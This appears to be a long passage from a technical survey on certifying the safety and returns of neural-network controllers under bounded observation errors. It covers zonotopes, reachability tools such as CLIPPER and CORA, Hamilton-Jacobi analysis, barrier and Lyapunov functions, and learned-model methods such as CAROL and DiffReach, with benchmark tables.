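The largest possible distance from the centre is exactly 0.25·0.5 + 0.25·0.1 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.2. In a nonlinear system, the straight lines that replace each curve add some error. These lines fit better over short ranges, so the program usually needs reasonable boxes to start from.

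A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The starting set of the test system is 0.5·c₁, and one step later it is 0.25·c₁ + 0.05·c₂, where c₂ stands for the observation error. Rotating a zonotope just rotates its vectors, so the rotating square from above stays a square of the same size. However, every step adds vectors for the new errors. To limit their number, programs replace the least important ones with a box, which brings back some of the wrapping error.

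CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of coefficients and can therefore have curved edges. In a hybrid zonotope, some coefficients can only be −1 or 1, so a single formula can describe many separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to represent ReLU networks with memory exactly. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign needs a two-valued coefficient, and n of these coefficients can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces. Zhang and Xu therefore limit n and approximate the remaining ReLUs. They choose which ones to approximate by the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU's graph, |l|·u/2 for inputs between a negative l and a positive u.

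A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, x − x³/6 plus the interval [−0.0003, 0.0003] is a Taylor model of sin(x) for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Taylor models suit smooth equations of motion better than neural networks, which often have kinks. CROWN-Reach therefore uses Taylor models for the dynamics and linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes.

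### Splitting an inconclusive problem

When alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds are inconclusive, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x. For x between −1 and 1, the parallel lines from the section on action values give an upper bound of x + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at x = 1. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes each ReLU linear on each half, which lowers the bound to the true maximum of 1.

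Splitting the set at every step can work where splitting only the starting set fails. Suppose the program analyses the test system with separate ranges and divides only the starting set into tiny pieces. Even from a single point, the enclosure grows to a radius of 0.05 after one step, 0.125 after two and 1.04 after six. However small the pieces are, this postpones the failure only from step 2 to step 6. If the program instead divides the current set into pieces at most 0.1 wide at every step, the radius follows r(t+1) = 0.5·r(t) + 0.1. It shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.275, and settles at 0.2, well inside the safe region. This takes ten pieces at first and fewer later.

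*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a program that can split at any step. It joins all T copies of the policy and the dynamics into one large calculation. It bounds nonlinear equations of motion with an upper and a lower plane, so bound propagation can treat them like another layer of the network. CLIPPER first makes a quick pass that draws a new box at every step. Where this is inconclusive, it expresses the bounds in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, as in the formula for x(2).

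CLIPPER can split either the state at some step or the input range of a neuron, and it picks the split that is expected to help most. On the competition benchmarks described below, it never picked a neuron. One of the controllers has 500 neurons, but the first pass found only seven whose input could have either sign. Most of the error came from the equations of motion. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, splitting at later steps as well as at the start gave final enclosures 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start.

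### Results on the competition benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify control systems. CLIPPER ran on 12 instances from the 2025 edition, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) documents. The instances have 2 to 12 state dimensions and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. They exclude three of the competition's systems: a double pendulum, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a cart with a pole.

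CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances and CORA solved 8. But four of the 12 specifications were false, and for these "solved" means only that the program computed an enclosure. Of the other eight, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. The table shows these eight and CORA's results from the 2026 competition, where the systems move in continuous time.

| Benchmark | State dimensions | Steps | CLIPPER, discrete time | CORA, discrete time | CORA, continuous time |
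|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | 5.2 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | 411.6 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
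| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | 33.4 s |

CORA is faster on the Unicycle and both navigation tasks, in which a vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably due to the wrapping effect, because CLIPPER still outputs each reachable set as a box and has to split more often to compensate. CLIPPER's advantage is clearest against two older programs that turn the whole problem into linear constraints with on-off variables. These took about 66 minutes and 4.5 hours on the Unicycle, and they support only four of the 12 instances.

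The number of dimensions doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The docking problem has only four, but nobody in either comparison certified it with CLIPPER or CORA. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulated spacecraft behaved well while CORA's enclosure kept growing. The docking specification may also be false, since the evidence for it is that random simulations found no violation. Training can greatly affect the running time. In the 2026 competition, CORA took seven minutes on the navigation controller with standard training and two seconds on one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

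Certification also depends on the size of the starting set. In 2026, CORA certified the cart-pole system only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

### What discretisation changes

For the comparison with CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps, which change the system by assuming that each state changes at a constant rate until the next step. No program could certify the discretised quadrotor, although CORA certified the continuous one in 33 seconds. Three of the four specifications that fail in discrete time hold in continuous time, according to CORA's 2026 results. A certificate for the discretised system therefore applies to the original only if one also bounds the difference between them.

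The length of the steps also matters. Akinwande and colleagues give a step of 1 second for the TORA task in the table, but they can't have used it, because a cart that starts in the middle of the starting set would then leave its permitted range by the third step, whatever the controller does. Five programs certified the task, so the actual steps were presumably shorter, and 20 of them would cover less than the 20 seconds of the original benchmark.

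### Adding observation errors

The controllers in all 12 of CLIPPER's instances read the true state, and the only disturbance is an error of at most 0.0001 in the Unicycle's acceleration. The certificates in the table therefore don't cover an attacker who falsifies observations.

To include observation error, the calculation gives the policy x(t) + e(t) instead of x(t), while the dynamics still use x(t). The error e(t) is a new input at every step, bounded by its permitted range. For the quadrotor, errors in all 12 observations over 50 steps add 600 inputs. Linear bounds can handle this many, but splitting each input's range in half would create 2⁶⁰⁰ pieces, so the program has to split the states instead.

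If a program accepts disturbances only in the dynamics, one can convert the observation error into an action error. If an observation error of size ε changes the action by at most L·ε, the program gives a sound result when it adds a disturbance of up to that size to the action. In the test system L is 0.5, so the disturbance is at most 0.05, and the bounds stay exact. For a deep network, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices often gives an L that is far too large, and the first approach gives better bounds.

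### Working backwards from the unsafe set

One can also work backward from the unsafe set to find the earlier states that lead to it. With observation errors, some states can lead to the unsafe set if the attacker chooses suitable errors, and others must lead to it whatever the attacker does.

In the test system, a vehicle at distance d from the centre can be at most 0.5·d + 0.05 from it after one step. It can therefore leave the safe region in one step only from a distance of more than 1.9, and within two steps only from more than 3.7. No permitted starting point is that far out. If the goal is to be within 0.2 of the centre, a vehicle that starts within 0.3 will always be there after one step, and one that starts within 0.5 may be. From 0.4, for example, the attacker can determine whether the vehicle reaches the goal in that step.

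To prove safety, the program needs an enclosure of all the states that may lead to the unsafe set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the program needs a set that contains only states that must lead to the goal. The usual enclosures don't work for this second set because they can include other states, which would make the proof unsound.

Both sets are hard to compute because a neural network can't simply be run in reverse. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* starts with the whole operating region and computes a box around all the states in it that may lead to the target. It then repeats the calculation inside this box, where the approximations are tighter, until the box stops shrinking. On the attitude-control task, the final box had 2,900 times less volume than the one an earlier program computed. For the states that must lead to the goal, the most successful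 version samples points from the box, keeps those that always reach the goal, and fits a smaller box among them. A forward calculation then has to confirm that every state in this smaller box reaches the goal, because sampling can't prove it.

FABRIC combines forward and backward analysis. For the Unicycle's 50 steps, it runs 47 steps forwards from the start and three steps backwards from the target. The system avoids the unsafe set if the forward sets never intersect it and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set. It reaches the goal if the last forward set lies entirely inside the set of states that must lead to the goal.

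With the largest Unicycle controller, a forward calculation alone took 49 minutes, while FABRIC took 6.4 minutes for the goal and 6.8 minutes for the unsafe set. One forward calculation proves both properties, so FABRIC was 3.7 times faster in total. On TORA, FABRIC was several times slower than the forward calculation. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for the unsafe set but slower for the goal.

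### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with false observations

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards on a grid. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with l(x) ≤ 0 in a failure state. V(x,t) is the smallest margin that the worst errors and disturbances can force between time t and the end of the episode. At the end it equals l(x), and before that it follows

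V(x,t) = min { l(x), lowest V(x′, t+Δt) over all permitted errors and disturbances }

where x′ is the state a short time Δt later. A start is safe if V is positive there. As Δt goes to zero, this rule becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

The same rule applies to the test system, with l(x) = 1 − |x| and whole steps in place of Δt. For a vehicle at the centre, V is 1 at the end, 0.95 one step earlier and 0.925 two steps earlier. V never falls below 0.9, because the attacker can't push the vehicle further than 0.1 from the centre.

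For simple controllers, Lin and colleagues find the worst observation error exactly. For neural networks, they use alpha-beta-CROWN to find the range of actions at each grid point, then let the attacker pick any action in that range. Because each grid point is a single state, this avoids the main problem with separate ranges in the test system.

In their taxiing example, the aircraft has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They measured the image-reading network's errors on a set of test images, then certified the controller for error limits that cover 99.68% of them. A single calculation took at most 2 seconds on a grid of 101 points in each of three dimensions. At ten images a second, a 20-second run has 200 images, and if errors in use resemble those in the test, an average of 0.6 images per run would have errors beyond the limits. One such error may not cause a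 failure, but the certificate no longer applies to that run.

Lin and colleagues' second example is a lunar rover whose position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. For one controller, they also simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random errors. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found, because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for long. The calculation also shows how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, and they use this to switch the headlights on only when necessary.

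The method was also compared with NNV, a program that propagates sets of states one time step at a time. Both computed the states from which a rover with false observations might hit an obstacle. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as the method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Much of the difference is due to the wrapping effect, the error that builds up because NNV encloses the states in a new box at every step. Without these boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so quickly that longer horizons were infeasible.

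A grid solution only approximates the solution of the differential equation, so a strict certificate needs an extra margin for the numerical error. The number of dimensions is the larger obstacle, as it is for any grid. Both of Lin and colleagues' systems have three dimensions, while the quadrotor has 12.

### Bounding the return

So far these methods have only decided whether the system stays safe. To bound the return as well, add the reward collected so far to the state as an extra variable R, which starts at zero and follows

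R(t+1) = R(t) + γᵗ·r(t)

The lowest value of R(T) in the final enclosure is then a certified lower bound on the return. In the test system, the agent earns 1 for each step at which the enclosure lies inside the safe region. If the enclosures keep the dependence between position and action, the certified return is T for every start between −0.5 and 0.5. If they use separate ranges for position and action, it is 2, because only the enclosures at steps 0 and 1 are safe.

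Other rewards work the same way. If the agent earns 1 − |x| per step, the enclosures certify a return of at least 89.2 over 100 steps. This bound is exact because the same attack is the worst one at every step.

Adding up the worst reward of each step can give a very loose bound if different steps have different worst attacks. Suppose the reward is the distance the vehicle moves to the right, with leftward movement negative. Adding the lowest reward at each of 100 steps gives −10.4, as if the vehicle could move left at every step. But the movements add up to the final position minus the starting position, which is never below −0.6. Linear bounds on R in terms of the starting state and the errors give this value, because the intermediate positions cancel.

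The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues treats the total cost of an episode as a single function and searches for the actions that minimise it. The same search can find the observation errors that minimise the return. Branch-and-bound then produces a certificate and the most harmful attack found so far.

Reachability analysis needs a bound on every error, so it can't directly handle the unbounded Gaussian noise of a smoothed policy. It can be applied if every unusually large noise value is counted as a failure. With σ = 0.3, the test system stays safe as long as no noise value exceeds 0.9, or 3σ, because the total observation error is then at most 1. Each value stays within this limit with probability 0.9973, so the certified probability of staying safe is 0.76 for 100 steps and 0.07 for 1,000. These guarantees are stronger than those from policy smoothing but weaker than those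 from the interval MDP (0.99 and 0.90). The interval MDP gives better results because it takes into account that a single large noise value rarely pushes the vehicle out of the safe region.

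## Guarantees that hold for any number of steps

The methods so far give a weaker bound or take more work as the horizon grows. The smoothing budget grows with the square root of the horizon, and reachability analysis has to enclose the reachable states at every additional step. A proof by induction avoids this. It needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave in one step under any permitted observation error. The set must also contain every permitted starting state and no unsafe state. The system then starts in the set and stays there, so it remains safe for any number of steps.

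In the test system, the first step of the reachability analysis is enough to prove that the vehicle stays safe forever. That step maps the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 into the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, which lies inside the original interval, so the vehicle earns a total reward of T over any horizon T.

The same reasoning gives the largest error the system can tolerate. If errors can be as large as ε, a vehicle in the safe region ends up at most 0.5 + 0.5·ε from the centre, so the safe region is invariant as long as ε is at most 1, which is ten times the budget of 0.1. This limit is exact, because with a larger ε an attacker who always pushes in the same direction eventually drives the vehicle out.

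The safe region usually isn't invariant. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. An invariant set has to exclude such states, so its boundary depends on both distance and speed. If the sensor can overstate the distance by a metre, the car has to start braking a metre earlier.

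### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B describes an invariant set by a formula: B is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, give three conditions that include observation errors:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted start.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
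- B(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)·B(s) for every state s and every permitted error e.

Here s′ is the next state when the policy acts on s + e, and κ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. If B(s) isn't positive, B(s′) can't be either, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the test system, B(x) = |x| − 1 works with κ = 0.5.

Zhi and colleagues treat the errors as random noise, but the third condition has to hold for every value the noise can take, so the proof also covers an attacker with the same limits. They found no barrier function for a cart-pole controller with errors of up to 0.03, or for the cart on a spring (TORA) with errors of up to 0.04. None can exist, because simulations with these errors reached unsafe states 207 times for the cart-pole and 1,113 times for TORA.

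A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fraction κ at every step. Such a function proves that the system stays in the region where V is below some level ρ and converges to the target. Observation errors make convergence impossible in the test system, because an attacker can hold the vehicle 0.1 from the centre forever.

The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a weaker condition for bounded disturbances:

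V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(s) + ψ(w)

where w is the disturbance and ψ(w) is at most v. If V(s) is at most ρ, then V(s′) is at most (1 − κ)·ρ + v, which doesn't exceed ρ as long as v ≤ κ·ρ. Here, w can be the observation error. For the test system, V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.5 and v = 0.05 show that every interval from −ρ to ρ with ρ ≥ 0.1 is invariant.

### Fitting a curved region into a box

The region where V < ρ usually has a curved edge, but neural-network verifiers check conditions over boxes. Earlier methods proved that V falls everywhere in a box, then took the largest region of the form V < ρ that fits inside. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires only that each state in the box either has V ≥ ρ or has a next state that is still in the box and has a lower V. The certified set is then the part of the box where V < ρ, which can extend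 to the edges of the box.

In their example, two coordinates shrink by 10% at every step and V is the squared distance from the centre. The earlier methods certify the largest circle inside a square, which covers 79% of the square's area, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The difference grows quickly with dimension, and in eight dimensions the largest ball fills only 1.6% of the box.

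The next state has to stay in the box because a system that moves in steps could otherwise jump to a point outside the box where V is low but nobody has checked the condition. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this with a larger region that contains every possible next state. If V is at least ρ everywhere in the larger region outside the box, no state in the box with V < ρ can jump out.

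### Training a policy together with its certificate

Most neural-network policies come without a Lyapunov function, and a function that suits one policy may fail for another. Yang and colleagues therefore train both together:

1. Start with a small box around the target, and write V so that it is always zero at the target and positive elsewhere.
2. Search the box for states that violate the condition, by moving many random points in the direction that makes the violation worse.
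3. Adjust the policy and V to remove these violations, with an extra term in the training objective that favours a larger certified region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 while gradually enlarging the box.
5. When the search finds no more violations, run alpha-beta-CROWN over the whole box, and use bisection to find the largest ρ that it can verify.

Only the last step provides a proof. Earlier methods also used exact solvers to find the counterexamples during training, which was much slower. Li and colleagues describe an alternative that trains directly on the verifier's bounds. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

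The tutorial's own code examples are small, such as a two-dimensional system in a box from −2 to 2. Yang and colleagues report larger cases:

| System | Controller sees | Dimensions | Box, measured from the target | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 12 in both dimensions | 33 s |
| Path tracking | full state | 2 | 3 in both dimensions | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 0.75 m in position, 90° of tilt | 1.1 hours |
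| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 72° in angle, 18° in its estimate | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 10 cm in height, 36° of tilt | 8.9 hours |

The certified regions are smaller still, since they include only states with V < ρ. For the quadrotor with lidar, the proof covers only flights that start within 10 centimetres of the intended height.

None of these proofs allows for observation errors. Including them would add one input per error, as in reachability analysis, so a quadrotor with errors in all six state variables would need a 12-dimensional box. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that disturbances make both training and verification much harder, because V has to decrease under every possible disturbance.

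Mistakes in the checking code can also invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found one in an earlier program's check of a six-dimensional aircraft model. The program was meant to skip only a tiny box around the target, where all six coordinates are close to zero, but it skipped every state where any coordinate was close to zero. This left 47% of the region unchecked. After its developers fixed the mistake, the program could no longer train a controller for this model.

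Every agent that stays safe forever has an invariant set, namely the set of all states it can reach. But this set may be too complicated for the chosen kind of function to represent, or training may fail to find it, so a failed search doesn't show that the agent is unsafe. A candidate function can come from any source, as long as the check is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the function, and an automatic solver or the proof checker Lean verifies it.

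### A controller that never overdoses

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) prove that a neural network never overdoses a patient with the antibiotic vancomycin, however many doses it gives. An overdose can damage the kidneys, but too little of the drug may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

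In the patient model, the body is a single volume that absorbs each oral dose and then eliminates it. Each dose produces a concentration curve that rises to a peak and then falls, and the total concentration is the sum of these curves.

The proof requires that the current concentration plus the peak of the next dose never exceeds the safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient has 8, the next dose may add at most 12. The doses must also be far enough apart for each to peak before the next is given. The drug already in the blood then only declines, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

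Each dose's peak is proportional to its size, which makes the condition simple enough for the network verifier Marabou to check. Marabou checks all concentrations up to the limit, for ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms. The proof assistant Rocq then checks the induction over doses. The specification language Vehicle translates the condition for both programs. Rocq uses Marabou's result as an assumption, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the proof. The Rocq proof covers all absorption and elimination rates, but Marabou has to run again for each patient's rates.

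The formula for the total concentration includes only doses given by the controller, so the theorem as stated covers only patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood. The same induction would work if the formula included the drug already there. The network never gives a dose of exactly zero, so near the limit the proof counts very small doses as zero. The model also assumes oral doses, but hospitals usually treat serious infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of the drug.

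The network receives the exact concentration, so the proof doesn't cover measurement errors. Extending it to cover them would be straightforward. If a reading can be 2 units too low, a reading of 8 could mean a concentration of 10, so the next dose could add only 10. If even the smallest dose could push the concentration over the limit, the controller would have to give none.

A network that never gave any vancomycin would also satisfy the theorem. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

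### Controllers that see only part of the state

A controller that can't see the full state usually relies on an observer, a program that estimates the state from past measurements. The proof then has to cover both the true state and the estimation error, which is why the pendulum in the table needs four dimensions instead of two. Yang and colleagues say theirs are the first formally verified neural controllers of this kind for nonlinear systems. But their certificates assume noise-free measurements, with uncertainty only in the starting state and its estimate, so they don't hold against an attacker who falsifies the lidar readings.

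One way to account for measurement noise is to prove a limit on the estimation error, then design a controller that is safe for every error within it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) proves such limits for learned observers of two oscillators, one with measurement noise of 1% of the peak signal. These limits apply only after the initial error has died down, and the method doesn't yet cover systems with a controller. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a rule for the controller that guarantees the true state stays in the safe set by keeping the estimated state inside a smaller set.

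*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters that correct a robot's commands when they might be unsafe. Some filters look for a command that is safe in every state the robot could be in. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar but can't tell whether it is slightly to the pillar's left or right. Steering left is safe in one case and dangerous in the other, so the filter may find no way past. Other filters use only the estimated position plus a margin, and tend to allow collisions when the estimation error is large.

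Their own filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the robot's uncontrolled motion, but uses only the estimated state to calculate the command's effect. After choosing a command, it can check whether this shortcut was valid. If the check succeeds, the command is safe for every possible state. At the pillar, no command is safe for every possible state, so the check must fail there, and only experiments support the filter's choice. In simulations that included a 12-dimensional quadrotor, the filter prevented collisions. A learned version, which has no formal guarantee, guided a four-legged robot through obstacles where a standard filter caused a collision.

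### Random noise without a limit

Invariant sets, like reachability analysis, don't work with unbounded Gaussian noise. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.3, a vehicle at the centre of its lane has about a 1 in 40 billion chance of leaving the safe region in a single step, even without an attack. It is certain to leave eventually, so any sound lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Truncating the noise at 0.9 would restore the proof of safety for all time, but the policy-smoothing theorem would no longer apply.

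For random systems, the barrier function B may sometimes increase, as long as its expected next value is never higher than its current value. This makes B a supermartingale, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. A gambler who starts with 10 cents and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a dollar. Similarly, if B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(s(0)).

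If the noise never dies down, one can let the expected value of B rise by up to c per step. If B is at least M in every unsafe state, Zhi and colleagues give the bound

P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (B(s(0)) + c·T)/M

They average over the observation noise, so this bound doesn't hold against an attacker. For a smoothed policy, the bound holds against an attacker if the condition is met for every error the attacker can add before the agent draws its noise.

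The bound depends strongly on the choice of B. For the smoothed test system, B(x) = x² gives c = 0.026 and M = 1, and the bound is vacuous after 29 steps. B(x) = exp(12·x²) gives c = 1.25, but M is about 163,000. With this B and a start at 0.5, the system is certified to stay safe with probability at least 0.999 for 100 steps and 0.992 for 1,000. The best earlier bounds, from the two-zone interval MDP, were 0.99 and 0.90. The certified return over 1,000 steps is about 996.

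This bound decreases linearly with the number of steps and reaches zero after about 130,000. Zhi and colleagues also give an exponential bound, but it is unsound for some of the constants they allow. For example, a system that fails with probability 0.1 at each step survives two steps with probability 0.81. If B is 0 before failure and 1 after it, α = 2 and β = 0.1 satisfy their condition, but their formula gives a lower bound of 0.85 on that survival probability.

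If B is scaled to be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and the expected value of 1 − B never falls by more than a fraction β in one step, then the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least (1 − B(s(0)))·(1 − β)^T. For 100,000 steps of the test system, this exponential bound certifies a safety probability of 0.46, compared with 0.23 from the straight-line bound.

### Bounding the return over any horizon

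A one-step condition can also bound the return. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a neural network h to bound the expected return of an agent with random observation noise. For a lower bound, h(s) must never exceed the next reward plus the expected value of h in the next state. The condition as printed uses the reward for the action the agent would take without noise, so it is sound only if the noise doesn't affect the reward at that step.

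Against an attacker, the condition has to hold for every permitted error instead of on average. To cover any horizon, look for a function h and a number g such that

r(s) + h(s′) ≥ g + h(s)

for every state and every permitted error. Adding this up over T steps cancels all the intermediate values of h, so the return is at least g·T + h(s(0)) − h(s(T)).

Suppose the test system, without added noise, earns 1 − |x| per step. With h(x) = −2·|x|, the left side of the condition is at least 1 − |x| − 2·(0.5·|x| + 0.05) = 0.9 − 2·|x|, so it holds with g = 0.9. The return over T steps is therefore at least 0.9·T − 1 for every start between −0.5 and 0.5. For 100 steps the bound is 89, just below the exact worst case of 89.2.

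## When the dynamics are learned or the inputs are images

Reachability analysis and the robust decision process need a formula for how the state changes, and they treat each observation as the state plus an error. Often neither condition holds. Engineers may know how a legged robot's feet grip the ground only from recorded data, and no formula gives the image that a camera will take from a given position. Policy smoothing requires neither condition, so it works on Atari frames, but its bounds weaken quickly as the horizon grows. The other methods need a substitute for the missing formula, usually a second neural network that imitates the dynamics or the camera. The proof then covers the agent together with the substitute, and it holds for the real system only if the substitute is accurate enough.

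### A learned model with a measured error

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduced CAROL, which trains a policy and a model of the environment together. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Comparing its predictions with held-out data gives an error limit η that a single prediction meets with probability at least 1 − ν. To bound the return under attack, CAROL draws a random starting state and runs the basic loop of reachability analysis through the model, with a separate range for each state variable and action. At each step up to the horizon T, it widens the predicted range by η and adds the lowest possible reward to a running total.

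Repeating this for N random starts gives an average A. At confidence 1 − α, the theorem then states

mean return under attack ≥ A − √(V/(α·N)) − (1 − (1 − ν)^T)·C

where V is the variance of the N results. The second term covers sampling error. With the 25 starts used in the experiments and 95% confidence, it equals about 0.9 standard deviations. The third term covers episodes in which some prediction misses the limit η, and C is the most that such misses can cost.

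This third term grows with the horizon. The experiments use ν = 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 65% for 10 steps and 88% for 20. In a deterministic environment with discrete states, C is the horizon times the range of rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the term for 10 steps is 6.5, out of a highest possible return of 10. The printed theorem for this case omits the 65% factor and subtracts the full 10, which makes the bound vacuous, but its proof supports subtracting only 6.5.

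For continuous states, the printed C is too small. Its derivation assumes that an error in the state affects the next state only through the policy's action, but the error also affects the next state directly. Suppose a policy always takes the same action, and the real robot moves a distance d further at each step than the model predicts. After ten steps the model is wrong by 10·d, but the derivation allows for only d. The formula multiplies L_E, which limits how fast the model's prediction changes with its inputs, by L_π, which limits how fast the policy's action changes with its input. Replacing L_E·L_π with L_E·(1 + L_π) fixes this step.

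CAROL also uses the range calculation in training. Its robustness loss is the difference between the ordinary predicted return and the worst-case return, and the weight on this loss rises while the difference exceeds a chosen limit. In the experiments, training rollouts cover only one step, which keeps the computation to about twice that of ordinary training.

### How far CAROL's certificates reach

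Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained Ant and Walker2d with observation errors of up to 0.05 in each state variable, and Hopper and HalfCheetah with errors of up to 0.075. They certified them only for errors of up to 1/255 (about 0.004), 13 to 19 times smaller than in training. Even so, the bounds stopped being useful at about 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, out of 1,000 in a full episode.

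CAROL's policies still had better certified returns than policies from two robust training methods that consider one step at a time. But the reported values are the averages A, without the last two terms of the theorem, so they are not complete lower bounds.

An attack with errors of up to 0.05 lowered CAROL's mean return on Ant only from 5,697 to 5,362. Without the robustness loss, the same base algorithm's return fell from 4,052 to 406. CAROL's policy may well be robust over a full episode, but the calculation can't prove it beyond short horizons.

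Much of the looseness in the bounds probably comes from storing states and actions as separate ranges, which also made the safe test system look unsafe. The measured model error is not the main obstacle. When Yang and colleagues set η to zero, the bounds rose but followed much the same trend, and only Walker2d gained noticeably longer horizons.

### Attacks that leave the training data

The theorem requires the error limit to hold with probability 1 − ν at every state and action. Held-out data shows only the share of recorded transitions that meet the limit, which is a weaker condition. If the model is inaccurate in some rarely visited region, an attacker can steer the agent there.

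Even in the test system, ordinary runs provide little training data for states where an attacker can hold the vehicle. An undisturbed vehicle halves its distance from the centre at every step, so almost all its recorded positions are very close to zero, but an attacker can keep it at a distance of 0.1 for the whole episode. The comparison between CAROL and the other training methods raises a similar concern, because it uses models trained on data from random policies, and a trained robot probably visits many states that a random policy rarely reaches.

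Bounding the model's error everywhere requires an assumption about how the error changes between measured points. Suppose the error can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, and every relevant combination of state and action lies within 0.05 of a measured one. Then the error at any of these combinations is at most 0.01 above the largest measured error. The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this approach is practical for the test system but infeasible for Ant.

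### Faster reachability with neural dynamics

DiffReach, the program in Shen and Chou's *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026), uses linear formulas plus an error interval for the dynamics and the controller, either of which can be a neural network. It passes these formulas from one to the other without first turning them into boxes, and so avoids CAROL's separate ranges. It runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics card, which makes it fast enough to use during training and planning.

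In one test, DiffReach followed 128 starting sets for 10 steps through a network with three layers of 96 neurons. It was about 100 times faster than a method that bounds all the steps jointly, and its sets were only slightly larger. For two larger systems, the table compares each enclosure with the spread of 100,000 simulated runs, which can only underestimate the true reachable set.

| System | State dimensions | Steps | Time | Width compared with simulations |
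|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 100 | 0.20 s | 1.4 times, for positions |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 100 | 0.05 s | 1.8 and 2.0 times, for the two coordinates of its tip |
| Ten-joint arm, split into 512 pieces | 40 | 100 | 0.39 s | 1.5 and 1.4 times |

These two systems appear to use known equations of motion. The learned models are much smaller. One uses five state variables to predict how a T-shaped object moves when a robot pushes it, and another predicts only a quadrotor's three position coordinates. Shen and Chou trained them with a penalty on the size of the reachable sets, which made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly less accurate. With the object-pushing model, a real robot arm could update its plan about ten times a second.

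The enclosures for the learned quadrotor model stayed fairly tight over longer horizons. Their median volume was 1.3 times that of the simulated sets at the original horizon, and 1.9 times when the horizon was five times as long. The neural controller that flies the quadrotor was harder to analyse. At the longest horizon, 42% of its enclosures became infinitely large, and the median ratio for the others was 18.6. Splitting each starting set into eight pieces lowered these figures to 24% and 6.2.

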